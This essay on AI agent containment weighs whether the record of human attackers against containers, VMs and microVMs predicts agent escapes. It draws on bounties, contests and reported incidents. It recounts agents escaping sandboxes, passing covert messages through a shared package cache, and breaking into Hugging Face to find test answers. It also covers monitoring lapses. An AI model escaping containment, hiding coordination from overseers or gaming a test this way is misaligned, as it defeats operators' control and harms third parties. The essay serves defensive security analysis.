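# Whether evidence about human attackers and sandboxes applies to containing AI agents

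## What isolation is and what has to be estimated

A sandbox is a restricted computing environment meant to keep the code inside it from affecting anything outside. Cloud companies use sandboxes to run many customers' programs on one machine, and security researchers use them to examine malicious files. More recently, developers have used them to contain AI agents, which are language models that can issue commands, write and run programs and contact other computers with little human supervision. Sandboxing is much older than agents, so most evidence about its strength comes from human attackers in contests, bug bounties, research and real intrusions.

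Suppose an operator (the person or organisation that runs an agent and its sandbox) is about to start a capable agent in a virtual machine, and a colleague remarks that hackers have rarely broken out of such machines. How much this should reassure the operator depends on why hackers rarely broke out. If virtual machines contain few usable flaws, that would protect the operator against an agent too. But it may be that few hackers tried, because there were easier targets elsewhere, or that those who tried ran out of time or skill, and neither of these would protect the operator against an agent.

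The colleague's confidence was normal until recently. In Trail of Bits' *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (2026), an engineer at the security firm calls a virtual machine the "generally accepted solution" for an agent that must download, build and debug software freely. The engineer recalls that for a long time the answer to whether an agent could escape from one was simply no. More recently the engineer's own answer had changed to maybe, and the engineer already suspected that GPT 5.6-Cyber, a model with strong hacking skills, would escape from an ordinary virtual machine if told to. The model escaped more than once, which removed the remaining doubt.

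### What each kind of sandbox shares with its host

The host is the real machine that a sandbox runs on. Its kernel, the core of the operating system, controls memory, files and devices, and programs get access to them through system calls. Sandboxes differ mainly in how much of the host the code inside can access.

A container shares the host's kernel. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper by Amazon engineers, explains that code in a Linux container calls the host kernel directly, and that the operator can limit this exposure by blocking some system calls. A trivial Linux program needs 15 different system calls and a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a tight filter breaks ordinary software. An agent that has to build and run whatever a task requires will usually need a loose filter. An attacker who takes over the kernel also controls every container on that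 machine.

A virtual machine (VM) is a simulated computer with its own kernel. A hypervisor, software that uses special features of the processor, separates it from the host. The design treats the inner kernel as untrusted, so code inside the VM can use every feature of that kernel, or even take it over, without gaining any access outside the VM. The VM and host are still not fully separate, because the VM needs a disk, a network connection and often a screen, and programs on the host have to imitate these devices. On Linux the usual pair is KVM, a hypervisor built into the host kernel, and QEMU, which imitates the devices. Agache and colleagues put QEMU at more than 1.4 million lines of code and KVM at another 120,000.

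A microVM is a virtual machine with most of the features removed, so that there is less code to attack. Firecracker, which Amazon wrote for its cloud service Lambda, keeps KVM but replaces QEMU with about 50,000 lines of code, 96% fewer than QEMU has. It provides a disk, a network connection and a simple text console, and leaves out USB, sound, video and much else. It still depends on the host's Linux kernel for memory, scheduling and disk access. When Trail of Bits tested the same agent against Firecracker, the agent crashed the host through flaws in that kernel. It did not escape, though the engineer says it might have with more time.

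Practitioners agree that VMs isolate workloads more strongly than containers, which share a kernel. Microsoft does not consider a shared kernel a sufficient boundary between hostile workloads. MITRE, an American non-profit that catalogues security threats, gives the usual reason, which is that a kernel typically has a larger attack surface (the code an attacker can reach) than a hypervisor. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends a hypervisor as the bare minimum. Before it had Firecracker, Amazon used containers to separate functions belonging to the same customer and VMs to separate customers. Much open-source agent software nevertheless runs in plain containers, for speed and compatibility.

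It is less certain how much safer one type is than another. Lines of code are a rough guide, since flaws do not spread evenly through a program. Agache and colleagues cite research that found only 3% of kernel bugs in frequently used code, which is mostly the code that their software calls, so a VM may be safer than a line count suggests. But they also list isolation among the goals that "remain stubbornly qualitative", unlike speed and memory use, for which they could set targets. Rashidi (2026), in *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents*, reviewed 39 papers and found that researchers almost never test isolation designs against one another on a shared benchmark. An operator who moves an agent from a container to a VM can be fairly sure of lowering the risk, but has no good figure for how much.

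### Two ways out

An agent escapes its sandbox when it gains outside access that its operator did not intend. It can do this by breaking the isolation software, which is the shared kernel for a container and the hypervisor or emulated devices for a VM. It can also go through an opening that the operator made, without breaking that software.

Operators make such openings because a sealed agent is of little use. An agent needs software packages, input files and usually some network access, and each of these requires a permitted service, meaning one outside the sandbox that the agent may contact. In July 2026, agents under test at OpenAI reached the public internet through a flaw in the service that supplied their packages. Other openings are configuration mistakes, such as a container with control over the program that starts containers, or a password that nobody changed. Experts make these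 mistakes too. Marchand and colleagues built SandboxEscapeBench, a set of 18 container-escape tasks with a deliberate weakness in each, and found during development that models were escaping by four unplanned routes. Two of these used default login credentials in the VM that surrounded the container.

The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) uses a protocol that rates host isolation (whether the model can compromise the machine it runs on) separately from network isolation (what the model can reach from there), with a third rating for the tools the model may use. The separation matters for anyone who cites the human record, meaning all the evidence on how isolation has fared against human attackers. Years of failed attacks on a hypervisor are evidence about that hypervisor, not about a package server that the operator set up last month.

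Software flaws also differ in who knows about them. A zero-day is a flaw unknown to the software's maintainers when someone uses it. A known unpatched flaw is one that the maintainers have disclosed or fixed, but that remains on a given machine because the fix has not reached it. The agent in the Trail of Bits test used both kinds. The maintainers had fixed one of the flaws without recognising it as a security problem, so the engineer's version of Linux never included the fix. That flaw still counts as known and unpatched, although an operator who installed every security update would still have had the flaw. A wrong setting is neither kind of flaw, and no update will remove it.

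### Where the question came from

The problem of confining a program is older than worries about AI. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how a customer could run someone else's program on private data without the program passing the data to its owner. He was concerned with leaks, and hardly at all with a program taking over the machine. The simplest rule he gave that would prevent leaks, total isolation, forbids the confined program to call any other program, but he called it impractical. Some of the leaks he listed use channels that are needed for legitimate reasons, such as the bill for the service, which the owner must see and in which the program can encode information. The services that a modern sandbox permits pose much the same problem.

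In *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment*, Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy (2017) replaced Lampson's program with a future human-level AI. They searched a public vulnerability database and found that critical flaws had been discovered in the previous two years in every major sandboxing and virtualisation product they looked at, at a rate that suggested many more would follow. They thought all the flaws easy enough for a human to find could probably be fixed, but saw no reason to believe that any of the products would then withstand a greater-than-human intelligence. They did not claim that the number of discovered flaws gives the probability of an escape, and it does not. They called for later work to set upper and lower bounds on an AI's ability to find particular types of flaw at different levels of intelligence.

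### The chance of an escape, in three factors

What the operator needs is narrower than a verdict on sandboxes in general. It is the chance that this agent escapes this sandbox in this period. The period has to be part of the question, since 1% per run and 1% per year are very different risks for someone who starts a thousand runs a week. (A run is one start-to-finish attempt by one agent at one task.) The chance breaks into three factors:

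P(escape) = P(tries) × P(gap, if it tries) × P(finds and uses the gap in time, if it tries and a gap exists)

*Trying* covers any step towards access that the operator did not intend, whatever the reason. An agent may try because someone told it to, because it read hostile text that misled it, or because its task is easier to finish from outside. Under this broad definition every escape involves a try, so the product is exact.

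A *gap* is a flaw or wrong setting that the agent can reach from inside its particular sandbox and use to get out. Many flaws are not gaps. The agent in the Trail of Bits experiment found a flaw in the part of QEMU that draws the screen, but it was useless because the VM ran without a screen. The agent found another flaw that could do little more than crash QEMU.

*In time* means before something stops the agent. That could be a person, a monitoring program, the end of the run, the token budget (the amount of text the model may read and write in a run) or a crash the agent causes.

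This split is a way to organize the estimate, and nobody has published it as a tested model. Marchand and colleagues come closest, with a remark that the risk depends on a model's motivation or intent as well as its capability.

In an example with invented numbers, an operator puts the chance that the agent tries at 0.1, the chance of a usable gap at 0.2, and the chance that the agent finds and uses it in time at 0.5. The product is 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.01, or 1%.

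The middle figure combines two risks, a usable flaw in the isolation software and a gap in the permitted services and settings. If each has probability 0.1 and they are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, close to the 0.2 above. If switching to a microVM halves the first probability to 0.05, the chance of at least one falls to 1 − 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.145. The overall risk falls by only about a quarter, because the switch does not make the package server any more secure.

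Estimating the factors separately can understate the risk, because agents may be more inclined to try when a gap is in plain view. In another example with invented numbers, half of all sandboxes have an obvious gap, agents try in 20% of the runs in those sandboxes and never in the others, and every try succeeds. Multiplying the average rate of trying (10%) by the average rate of gaps (50%) gives a risk of 5%, but the true figure is 10%, because every try happens where there is a gap. This is why the second factor in the formula is the chance of a gap *if the agent tries*.

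The breakdown also clarifies what an experiment measured. In SandboxEscapeBench, the researchers tell the agent to escape and plant a weakness, which fixes the first two factors at 1, and nobody watches for an intrusion. The success rate therefore estimates the third factor under conditions that favour the agent, and Marchand and colleagues warn against reading it as the likelihood that a defended system would be compromised. The Trail of Bits engineer also told the agent to escape but planted nothing, so that test gives evidence about the second and third factors combined, for one machine. The test also favoured the agent, because the engineer restarted the host when an attempt froze it, whereas a real operator might have taken the freeze as a warning.

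The human record is a product of the same kind, with an extra factor for attackers who must first get into the sandbox from outside. We can't tell from the product alone which factor made it small. Suppose one potential attacker in a hundred breaks out of a certain VM. Either one in a hundred tries and all of those succeed, or all of them try and one in a hundred succeeds. An agent that is certain to try and is exactly as able as those people would escape every time in the first case and one time in a hundred in the second.

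Six differences between human attackers and agents bear on these factors:

| Difference | Factor it mainly changes | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | Trying | A hacker has chosen to attack; an agent usually has some other task |
| Patching | Gap | A known flaw stays usable until the fix reaches the host |
| Starting position | Finding and using | The agent runs code inside from the first moment; many hackers must break in first |
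| Effort | Finding and using | Longer runs, and more of them, allow more of the search to fail |
| Knowledge | Finding and using | One escape may call for knowledge of kernels, networks and processors together |
| Operator's power to watch and stop | Finding and using, also gap | The operator can end a run, and can remove services before it starts |

Most of the differences between humans and agents affect the third factor, so human success rates are the least safe evidence to apply to agents. Evidence about the chance of a gap should apply best, since that chance depends on the sandbox and its settings rather than on who is inside. Even there, the human record contains only the flaws that people have found and reported.

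## Three views of how far the human record applies

Much of the recent argument about containing agents concerns an event in July 2026, when the agents that had escaped from OpenAI's test environment broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to look for answers to the test they were taking. Security researchers and AI-safety researchers drew different lessons from this. Few of them directly addressed how far evidence about human hackers applies to agents, but what they said implies a position. Some treat the human record as a fair guide, while others think it makes sandboxes look safer than they are. Hardly anyone argues that the record makes sandboxes look weaker than they are, although people on both sides accept parts of that view.

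### The record applies

Security engineers have long designed isolation for hostile code that is already running. A cloud company rents machines to strangers and has to assume that some of them mean harm. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, AI control researcher Buck Shlegeris gives the example of Amazon's cloud, where no customer should be able to reach another customer's private files, whatever code they run. His example supports the view that an AI agent is just another customer, though he does not draw that conclusion himself. A person who attacks a cloud company from a rented virtual machine starts inside the machine, as an agent does, and the hypervisor has the same flaws in both cases.

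Test results partly support this view. Help Net Security's *Breaking out* (2026) reports that every successful escape in SandboxEscapeBench used a known misconfiguration or a publicly disclosed flaw, and that the tests found no new flaws. This is limited support, because a model that can use a planted weakness has no reason to look for another. The agent in the Trail of Bits test did find zero-days, but they were kinds of programming error that human researchers have reported for decades, such as copying data past the end of a buffer.

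OpenAI comes closest to stating this view in its August 2026 report on the escape, where it writes that groups of agents on the offensive "do not rewrite the rules of security intrusions". It adds in the same sentence that they greatly increase what an attacker can do and call for stricter defences. OpenAI still regards the old fundamentals as vital, including strong authentication and least privilege (giving each user or program only the access it needs), but warns against assuming that any single control is fully robust. It does not claim that these defences will work as often as they did against people, which an operator would have to assume in order to use a success rate from the human record.

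The Trail of Bits engineer advises operators to treat capable agents as an "advanced persistent threat", the security term for a skilled, well-funded group, often working for a government, that may keep at one target for months. This places agents at the top of the range of human attackers. It also means that most of the reassuring evidence about sandboxes hardly matters, because it comes from casual intruders and automated scans. The relevant evidence is how a sandbox fared against the few groups able to write a new exploit for it, which is scarce, partly because such groups do not publish their results.

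*How we contain Claude across products* describes how Anthropic relied on the human record in deciding which parts of its containment to review. Its chat product runs code in gVisor, which handles a container's system calls so that few reach the host's kernel. Anthropic also uses seccomp, a Linux feature that blocks system calls. Developers had hardened both against well-resourced adversaries for far longer than agents have existed, so Anthropic focused its review on the newer parts that it had written itself. Anthropic reports that the older parts have been dependable but that its own proxy, which decides which outside addresses an agent may contact, failed. Outsiders had reported that hidden instructions in a malicious file in a user's folder could lead Claude to send the user's other files to an attacker's account. The files left through an Anthropic service that the proxy was supposed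 to permit.

Evidence about human attackers applies to AI agents about as well here as it ever does. Anthropic used the human record to judge particular programs that attackers had tested for years, and inferred nothing from it about new ones. However, Anthropic does not say how often its models tried to get past gVisor, so gVisor may have seemed "dependable" partly because they seldom tried.

Many security practitioners say the July escape was an ordinary failure by the operator. Willison (2026) quotes the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, who believes that an openly available model from 2025, with suitable tools, could do the same in most networks. "This is only surprising because you assume OpenAI has sounder sandboxes," Ptacek wrote. Joshua Saxe, formerly AI security lead at Meta, says in ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse, Now?* that the industry knew this could happen and did not take basic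 measures to prevent it. In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the head of Coder, a software vendor, also blames a poorly built sandbox and expects that a properly configured one would have changed the outcome.

Some facts support their view. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, the cryptographer Matthew Green (2026) lists several lapses. In late May, an OpenAI team saw an agent posting on an improvised message board and did nothing. After the agents' traffic crashed the package server in early July, staff rebuilt it without fixing a kernel flaw that had been public for weeks. If lapses like these explain the escape, it belongs with the many intrusions in which people got in through a neglected machine, and the human record covers those well.

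This argument's weakness is that it explains only one incident. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents* accepts that known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face attack, but rejects the idea that containing agents is a matter of applying thirty-year-old security methods to a new domain. It argues that agents keep getting more capable, so control will keep pace only with enough investment. A careful operator would probably have stopped the agents of July 2026, but that is weak evidence about how one will fare against later agents.

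People who accept the record as a guide can still be pessimistic about containment. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has audited security at dozens of technology companies. In Booth's *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (2026), she says that sandboxes are "notoriously insecure" and that an environment from which models can reach a package service was never truly sealed. Khlaaf and Anthropic both argue from experience that predates agents, but they reach different conclusions because Anthropic is discussing a few hardened programs, while Khlaaf is discussing sandboxes as companies actually build them.

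### The record makes sandboxes look safer than they are

OpenAI's report also states the opposing case most clearly. It says organisations should stop assuming that sophisticated attacks need continuous human direction or are "constrained by the attention and coordination limits of individual human attackers". Agents can persist across tasks, share what they find and build on one another's progress. They can also combine weaknesses that look harmless when a defender assesses them one at a time.

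Much of the human record consists of targets that people gave up on. Suppose a researcher spends two weeks on one emulated device, finds nothing and moves to an easier target. The device is then recorded as having held. If an agent would have continued, or if fifty agents would have divided the work between them, the researcher's failure is poor evidence about what agents would find.

Rafe Pilling, who directs threat intelligence at the security company Sophos, makes a similar point in IT Brew's *OpenAI’s cutting-edge models broke free of their sandbox*. He says defenders faced persistent intrusion without the "taking breaks and sleeping" they get from a human adversary, and concludes that such models should be tested on machines with no internet connection. This contrast applies best to a lone hacker, though. A state-backed group can work in shifts and share notes, and OpenAI specified "individual"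 human attackers. Anyone whose baseline is already an advanced persistent threat therefore needs a smaller correction for stamina and teamwork.

In a passage that Willison reproduces, Green notes that agents in separately isolated sandboxes found they could leave instructions for each other in a shared package cache, and that these instructions changed what the recipients did. Agents could influence one another this way even if every sandbox kept its own agent away from the host, and a test with one attacker in one sandbox would miss it. Green worries about a worm, hostile text that one agent passes to the next through email or shared documents. For an operator, the more immediate problem is that a thousand sandboxes sharing one service may not be a thousand separate trials.

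TechTalks' *Why sandboxing OpenClaw doesn’t stop data exfiltration* (2026) observes that a sandbox for conventional software succeeds if the program cannot break out into the host. With an agent, "the threat actor is inside the perimeter", and outside text may trick the agent into handing over secrets through a channel that the operator left open. When the security firm Lasso reported attacks of this sort, Nvidia replied that they fell outside its bug bounty because the sandbox had behaved as configured. That is reasonable for a vendor, but bounties are one of the main sources of the human record, and this bounty's rules exclude a class of failure that an operator would want to count.

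People who think the record applies reply that cloud companies have always faced attackers who start inside. Each side is right about some of the evidence. Research on breaking out of VMs does assume an attacker with code inside, but figures on real intrusions mostly concern people who had to get in first, which an agent never has to do.

Shlegeris gives a different reason for distrusting the good record of locked-down systems: useful agents may need more access than those systems allow. He compares agents with two groups that companies already guard against. Outsiders, such as a cloud service's customers, are numerous but need only narrow access, which a company can restrict with automatic rules. Insiders, such as its engineers, need broad access, so the company relies on people to check them, for example by having a second engineer approve a sensitive command. This works because engineers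 are few, and because the company can dismiss an engineer it catches probing its defences, or call the police. Agents doing engineers' work would need an insider's access but, like outsiders, would outnumber the people checking them.

Shlegeris says he is unsure that agents will need such wide access, and several readers of his post doubt it. One thinks a company could get most of the benefit from a small part of the access, and another expects companies to split the work among agents with narrow roles, as they already do with staff. The evidence from locked-down systems remains relevant if those readers are right, but if agents do need wide access, few of them will work in such systems.

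Others distrust the record because of its age. In *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, Schneier (2026) writes that this approach "won't work". James Mickens, a computer scientist at Harvard, recalls in the Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026) that when his group published designs meant to make escapes harder in 2025, some people still told them they were guarding against science fiction. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, a non-profit, told Booth that the world should prepare for a time when even best practices are not good enough. The skill of the best human hackers changes slowly, so a rate measured on them last year is still a fair guide this year, but a rate measured on agents goes out of date when the next model arrives, as does any estimate of how agents compare with people.

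Almost all of this case concerns whether the human record makes sandboxes look safer. None of these writers says how much safer, and an operator would act differently if sandboxes looked twice as safe rather than a hundred times as safe.

### The record makes sandboxes look weaker than they are

No prominent security or AI-safety writer seems to hold all of this view, so the case for it has to be drawn from several people who each argue for part of it. An operator sets an agent's goal, working time and tools before it starts, and can then read its output and end the run. A company has no such control over a hacker. Contest winners and patient intruders worked without these restrictions, so escape rates measured on them would be too high for an agent under a competent operator.

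The part about surroundings has the most support. Anthropic reasons that credentials kept out of a sandbox cannot leak from it, whether the cause is a careless user, an inventive model or an attacker. Trail of Bits, though pessimistic about VMs, recommends time limits on agent runs, a fresh environment for each use, logging and active monitoring.

Dwayne McDaniel, of the security company GitGuardian, wants people to think of agents as disposable, as they already think of machines rented in the cloud. "Something gets sick, you kill it," he says of the cloud machines in SC Media's *Black Hat* (2026). An opinion column, SC Media's *AI agents need boundaries they can’t override*, recommends that before giving an agent access to anything sensitive, the operator block its task, break one of its tools or feed it hostile text, and check that the controls stop what it attempts. Companies hire people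 to play the attacker, but they cannot rehearse against the person who will later attack them. An operator can come close to doing so with an agent by running the same model in advance.

Operators also choose the task. IBM's experts point out in *AI hacking tests exposed an enterprise security problem* that the agents in the recent incidents had offensive goals and reduced safeguards, conditions far removed from ordinary use. OpenAI reports that in preliminary experiments its models' tendency to attack systems outside their task could fall to less than 1% of the baseline when they ran with the tools and instructions of its Codex coding product. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. Both claims come from the company whose containment failed, and the one about monitoring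 was made in hindsight. Yet no defender has ever been able to read a human hacker's reasoning as it happens, so the human record has no counterpart to even a much less reliable monitor.

The one public claim of success comes from Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. After agents under test at UK AISI took unauthorised actions, he said that the institute "caught it and stopped it quickly", according to The Indian Express' *After incidents involving AI agents*. Narayan was speaking for his own government's institute, and the agents had already acted against real people and companies before it stopped them.

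Among AI-safety writers, Shlegeris comes closest to endorsing this view when he concedes that defenders "have a bunch of advantages too", though he does not list them. A reader of his post goes further, arguing that a properly aligned AI is easier to control than a person because it won't plug in a USB stick it found in a car park. This argument depends on the AI being properly aligned, and an operator who could be sure of that would have little need for the sandbox.

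Zack Korman, who runs a company that sells oversight of agents, is confident in what people will do after an agent escapes. In *This Cybersecurity Expert Is Confident That Humanity Will SURVIVE*, an interview by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he expects security failures to leave people plenty of time to learn and respond. But he has also written a piece called "3 reasons sandboxing won't secure your AI agent".

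The first of two objections to the whole case is that it exaggerates the contrast between a company facing hackers and an operator containing an AI agent. Companies also watch for hackers, and Shlegeris notes that they employ staff to investigate anything odd in the hope of catching an intruder who has already crossed one boundary. A cloud company can also shut down a customer's machine. The remaining differences are that the operator controls the agent's task, tools and time, and can see its reasoning.

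The other objection is that operators often don't use the power they have. On June 27 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity in its research environment. Staff traced it to agents that were using the package server as a message board and as a way into the network, and advised that there was no need to stop the run. The attack on Hugging Face began two weeks later. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models under evaluation ran on a separate system, which the company did not monitor by default. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of the permission requests its coding agent showed them, and paid less attention the more requests they saw. It also found that the VM around one of its products shut out customers' security software, so administrators had to read logs afterwards. Stronger isolation can therefore reduce the visibility that this view depends on.

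### Where the views part

Some of the disagreement is about words. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes breaking in from breaking out and warns that people who confuse the two misunderstand each other. At Hugging Face, the agents attacked a company from outside, over the internet, and the human record on break-ins applies to that with little adjustment. Their exit from OpenAI's environment was a separate event, and only that event bears on sandboxes.

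One could also hold that the human record understates both what agents can do and what operators can prevent. To use invented numbers again, suppose the record implies that 2% of skilled attackers would get out of a certain VM in a week. An agent's persistence might raise that to 10%, and an operator who stops four attempts in five would bring it back to 2%. The result would match the human figure only by coincidence, and only while the operator kept watching.

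The two effects also interact, because a faster agent leaves less time to stop it. OpenAI now aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a worrying sign, and expects them to pause the activity if it hasn't been shown to be a false alarm after another 30 minutes. An agent that escapes less than an hour after the first sign could get out before the pause, even if staff met both deadlines.

Evidence could settle, or at least narrow, the following questions:

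- How often have sandboxes held against people who could already run code inside them, leaving out everyone who had to break in first?
- When agents get out, do they use the kinds of flaw and wrong setting that people have used, or kinds that nobody had thought to check? New kinds would count heavily against relying on the record.
- How much does the chance of an escape rise when an attempt lasts ten times as long, or when the operator starts a thousand runs instead of one?
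- Does it rise further when agents in separate sandboxes can leave each other messages?
- After a fix becomes public, can an agent turn it into a working escape before operators install it, and how does its speed compare with a skilled person's?
- Do agents link flaws in different parts of a system that human specialists, each knowing one part, would have left unconnected?
- How often does an agent with an ordinary task, and no instruction to escape, try to get out anyway?
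- What share of attempts do operators stop while they are happening, as opposed to finding them in the logs later? If the share is high even for capable agents, the human record is too gloomy for any operator who keeps watch.

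## What the record of human attackers counts and leaves out

To estimate an escape rate from the human record, an operator needs to know how many attackers tried to escape and how many succeeded. The record rarely includes how many tried. It also mixes four kinds of evidence about attackers in quite different situations.

| Source | Who the attackers are | What people count | Number of tries | What they miss |
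|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounties and contests | People with code already inside, working for a prize under known rules | Exploits that meet the rules | Some contests publish it; bounties rarely do | People who gave up, and flaws outside the rules |
| Academic and company research | Specialists who chose their target | Published escapes | Almost never reported | Projects that found nothing |
| Real intrusions | Criminals and spies, most of whom start outside | Break-ins that someone noticed and disclosed | Unknown | Quiet escapes, and intruders who had no need to escape |
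| Public clouds | Customers with code already inside, very few of them hostile | Disclosed breaches between customers | Vast numbers of programs, but an unknown number of attacks | How many customers tried, and how hard |

### Bounties and contests

Bug bounties pay outsiders to report flaws. Two of Google's, kernelCTF and kvmCTF, provide the best evidence about attackers who start inside a system. Both are named after "capture the flag", a contest in which an attacker proves success by retrieving a hidden piece of text. kernelCTF covers the Linux kernel, which separates a container from its host. The attacker starts as an ordinary user of the machine and must take full control of it. In kvmCTF, the attacker starts inside a virtual machine and must attack the host through the KVM hypervisor.

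In kvmCTF, described in Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024), participants book time slots on a real machine that runs a single VM. A full escape earns $250,000, and lesser results, such as reading some of the host's memory or making it unavailable, earn between $10,000 and $100,000. The flaw must be a zero-day. According to Dark Reading's *Google opens $250K bug bounty contest for VM hypervisor*, nobody had submitted anything when the contest launched. Ars Technica's *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes* (2026) reported that Google paid the top reward for Januscape, a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 16 years.

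The payment shows that a full escape was possible. It is weak evidence about how hard such escapes are to find, because Google's announcements list the prizes but not how many people booked a slot and won nothing.

The rules also determine which escapes count. Dark Reading notes that kvmCTF excludes flaws that start in QEMU, although many ordinary VMs depend on QEMU as much as on KVM. In October 2026 the researcher Paulos Yibelo disclosed a flaw that allowed an escape from a Firecracker microVM. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* places the flaw in the host kernel's networking code, outside KVM, so kvmCTF's launch rules would not have covered it. Yibelo found it in a bounty that the cloud company Vercel had set up with broader rules. ITPro's *This company wants you to break out of its security sandbox* describes how Vercel put participants inside one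 of its sandboxes for two weeks and invited them to reach the host, interfere with another customer's sandbox or get past the firewall.

kernelCTF accepts recently fixed flaws as well as zero-days. In rules written when it was about to move from Linux 6.1 to 6.6, Google offered $21,337 for breaking the newest long-term version of the kernel. It added $10,000 for an exploit that worked in 90% of runs, $20,000 for one that did without a kernel feature attackers often rely on, and $20,000 for a zero-day. These sums come to $71,337. A submission could earn more by defeating other targets, up to a total that Google's *Learnings from kCTF VRP's 42 Linux kernel exploits submissions* (2023) put at $133,337.

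Under those rules Google paid only the first success against each version of the main target, and it changed the version every two to four weeks on average. At that pace there could be at most 13 to 26 winners a year, however many teams were able to break the kernel. The 90% test does produce a success rate with a known number of tries, but it measures how reliably a finished exploit works, while an operator needs to know how likely an attacker is to produce one.

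Google had paid out $1.8 million by June 2023, and the results to that date also show that people search unevenly. In the final year of that period, 60% of submissions exploited one kernel component, io_uring, which speeds up the reading and writing of data. Every submission that got past Google's experimental defences also exploited it. Google then restricted io_uring in its own products and later disabled it on kernelCTF's main target. A success rate from before that change would be a poor guide to a kernel without io_uring, because attackers could no longer use the component they had exploited most, and nobody had measured how long they would take to find another way in.

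Google's *VRP 2025 Year in Review* reports that the company paid over $17 million to more than 700 researchers across all its bounties, but gives no separate figure for kernelCTF or kvmCTF.

Contests record failures better, because teams enter in advance and make their attempts in front of the organisers. At Pwn2Own, a long-running hacking contest, the organisers list failed attempts as well as successes. Childs (2026), in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026*, counted 22 entries on the first day of the May contest and reported that the contest paid $1,298,250 in total for 47 zero-days. One winning entry earned $200,000 for breaking VMware ESXi, a widely used hypervisor, in a way that affected other customers' machines, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Security Researchers Find 47 Zero-Days at Pwn2Own Berlin* (2026).

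A contest's success rate depends heavily on who enters. CyberMaterial's *Zeroday Cloud awards big bug bounty* reports that 85% of 13 attempts succeeded at a contest to hack cloud software. Teams tend to enter once they have an exploit that works on their own machines, so the figure mostly measures how often prepared exploits work on someone else's. It doesn't measure an attacker's chance of breaking into a cloud, because it leaves out the weeks or months of failure before the contest and the teams that found nothing and didn't enter.

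Bounty results are also ceasing to measure humans alone. Nebusec's *From a Netfilter Bug to kernelCTF* (2026) describes an automated system, built on language models, that its developers credit with more than 300 Linux kernel bugs and several kernelCTF wins. Yibelo's team used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol as the main reasoning engine in its research and put the model's cost at under $700. A purely human baseline should probably end around 2025, because later results increasingly come from people working with the systems that the operator is trying to contain.

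### Research, real intrusions and public clouds

Researchers usually publish what they manage to break. In 2021 Felix Wilhelm of Project Zero, Google's team for finding zero-days, described an escape through KVM that didn't rely on flaws in programs such as QEMU. He believed this was the first public account of its kind (Wilhelm, 2021), although KVM was by then well over ten years old. KVM had contained at least one such flaw, Januscape, since 2010, but someone reading the literature in 2020 might have inferred that it had none.

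The inference would still have been partly right. In SC Media's *Linux bug dormant for 16 years can cause a VM escape*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs explains that most standard deployments never run the code that contains Januscape. It runs when an operator puts one VM inside another, and because this is optional, few people had reviewed the code. KVM's good record was therefore better evidence for operators with a standard setup than for those who nested VMs.

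Unlike bounties, real intrusions involve real motives and real defenders, but most of the attackers start outside the virtual machine (VM). An intruder who gets into a company's VM may find the customer data or passwords there and have no reason to go further. Escapes do occur. In March 2025 Broadcom, which owns VMware, warned that attackers appeared to be already using flaws that let them out of a VM. But calculating an escape rate would require knowing how many intruders got inside a VM and then tried to leave it, and nobody collects that figure.

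Public clouds provide the most persuasive evidence for sandboxes, because an attacker who rents a VM starts inside it, as an agent does. An escape could also expose many companies at once. Wilhelm notes that almost all large clouds except Microsoft's Azure run on KVM, so a single flaw could be very valuable. If escaping from KVM were easy, breaches between customers would be common, but publicly known cases are rare.

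This argument works well against the idea that virtual machines are easy to escape. If a moderately skilled customer could find a way out in a weekend, someone would have done it and caused visible damage. The argument is weaker for flaws that take an expert team months to find, because few customers would make the effort and those who succeeded might keep quiet.

The argument also depends on how cloud companies run their machines, which an operator may not be able to copy. According to iTnews, Amazon said that the flaw behind Yibelo's escape did not affect its own services, including the Firecracker-based Lambda. But Cybernews' *Massive zero-day* reports that Vercel confirmed the flaw in its sandbox, which runs Firecracker on whole machines rented from Amazon. Firecracker's good record at Amazon therefore did not mean that another company running it on its own hosts was safe. Yibelo's published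 demonstration ran Firecracker without a protective layer that production systems are supposed to use. That layer would have limited what an attacker could do after taking over Firecracker.

### Three biases in the record

The first bias comes from unreported failures. Suppose the public record for some hypervisor contains five escapes. If ten teams tried, half succeeded, but if five thousand tried, the rate was one in a thousand. Without knowing how many teams tried, people who read only the write-ups of successful attacks will tend to think hypervisors are weak, while those who notice how few write-ups there are will tend to think they are strong.

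When a failed escape attempt does become public, the report often comes from the company that built the sandbox. According to ITPro, Vercel had an openly available AI model try to escape Vercel's sandbox before its challenge, and the model failed. Yibelo's team then escaped using a different model directed by human experts, so the first result, though genuine, was evidence about only one attacker.

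Successful attacks that go undetected are missing from the record, which makes attackers look less capable than they are. UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* stated in July 2026 that there were no known attacks using Januscape. This is limited reassurance, because defenders did not know the flaw existed until that summer and had little idea what to look for before then. An attacker who takes control of the host also controls the machine where a defender would look for signs of the escape.

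Money can also keep flaws out of the record. Vercel paid Yibelo $50,000, the most its challenge allowed for one finding. Cybernews quotes an engineer who thought the flaw would fetch $1 million on the black market. That is one person's guess, but even a much smaller premium would tempt some finders to sell, and the buyer would want the flaw kept secret. Yibelo also says that many talented hackers don't report bugs because the system for handling reports is such a mess. Bounty records therefore include only flaws whose finders were willing to go through that system.

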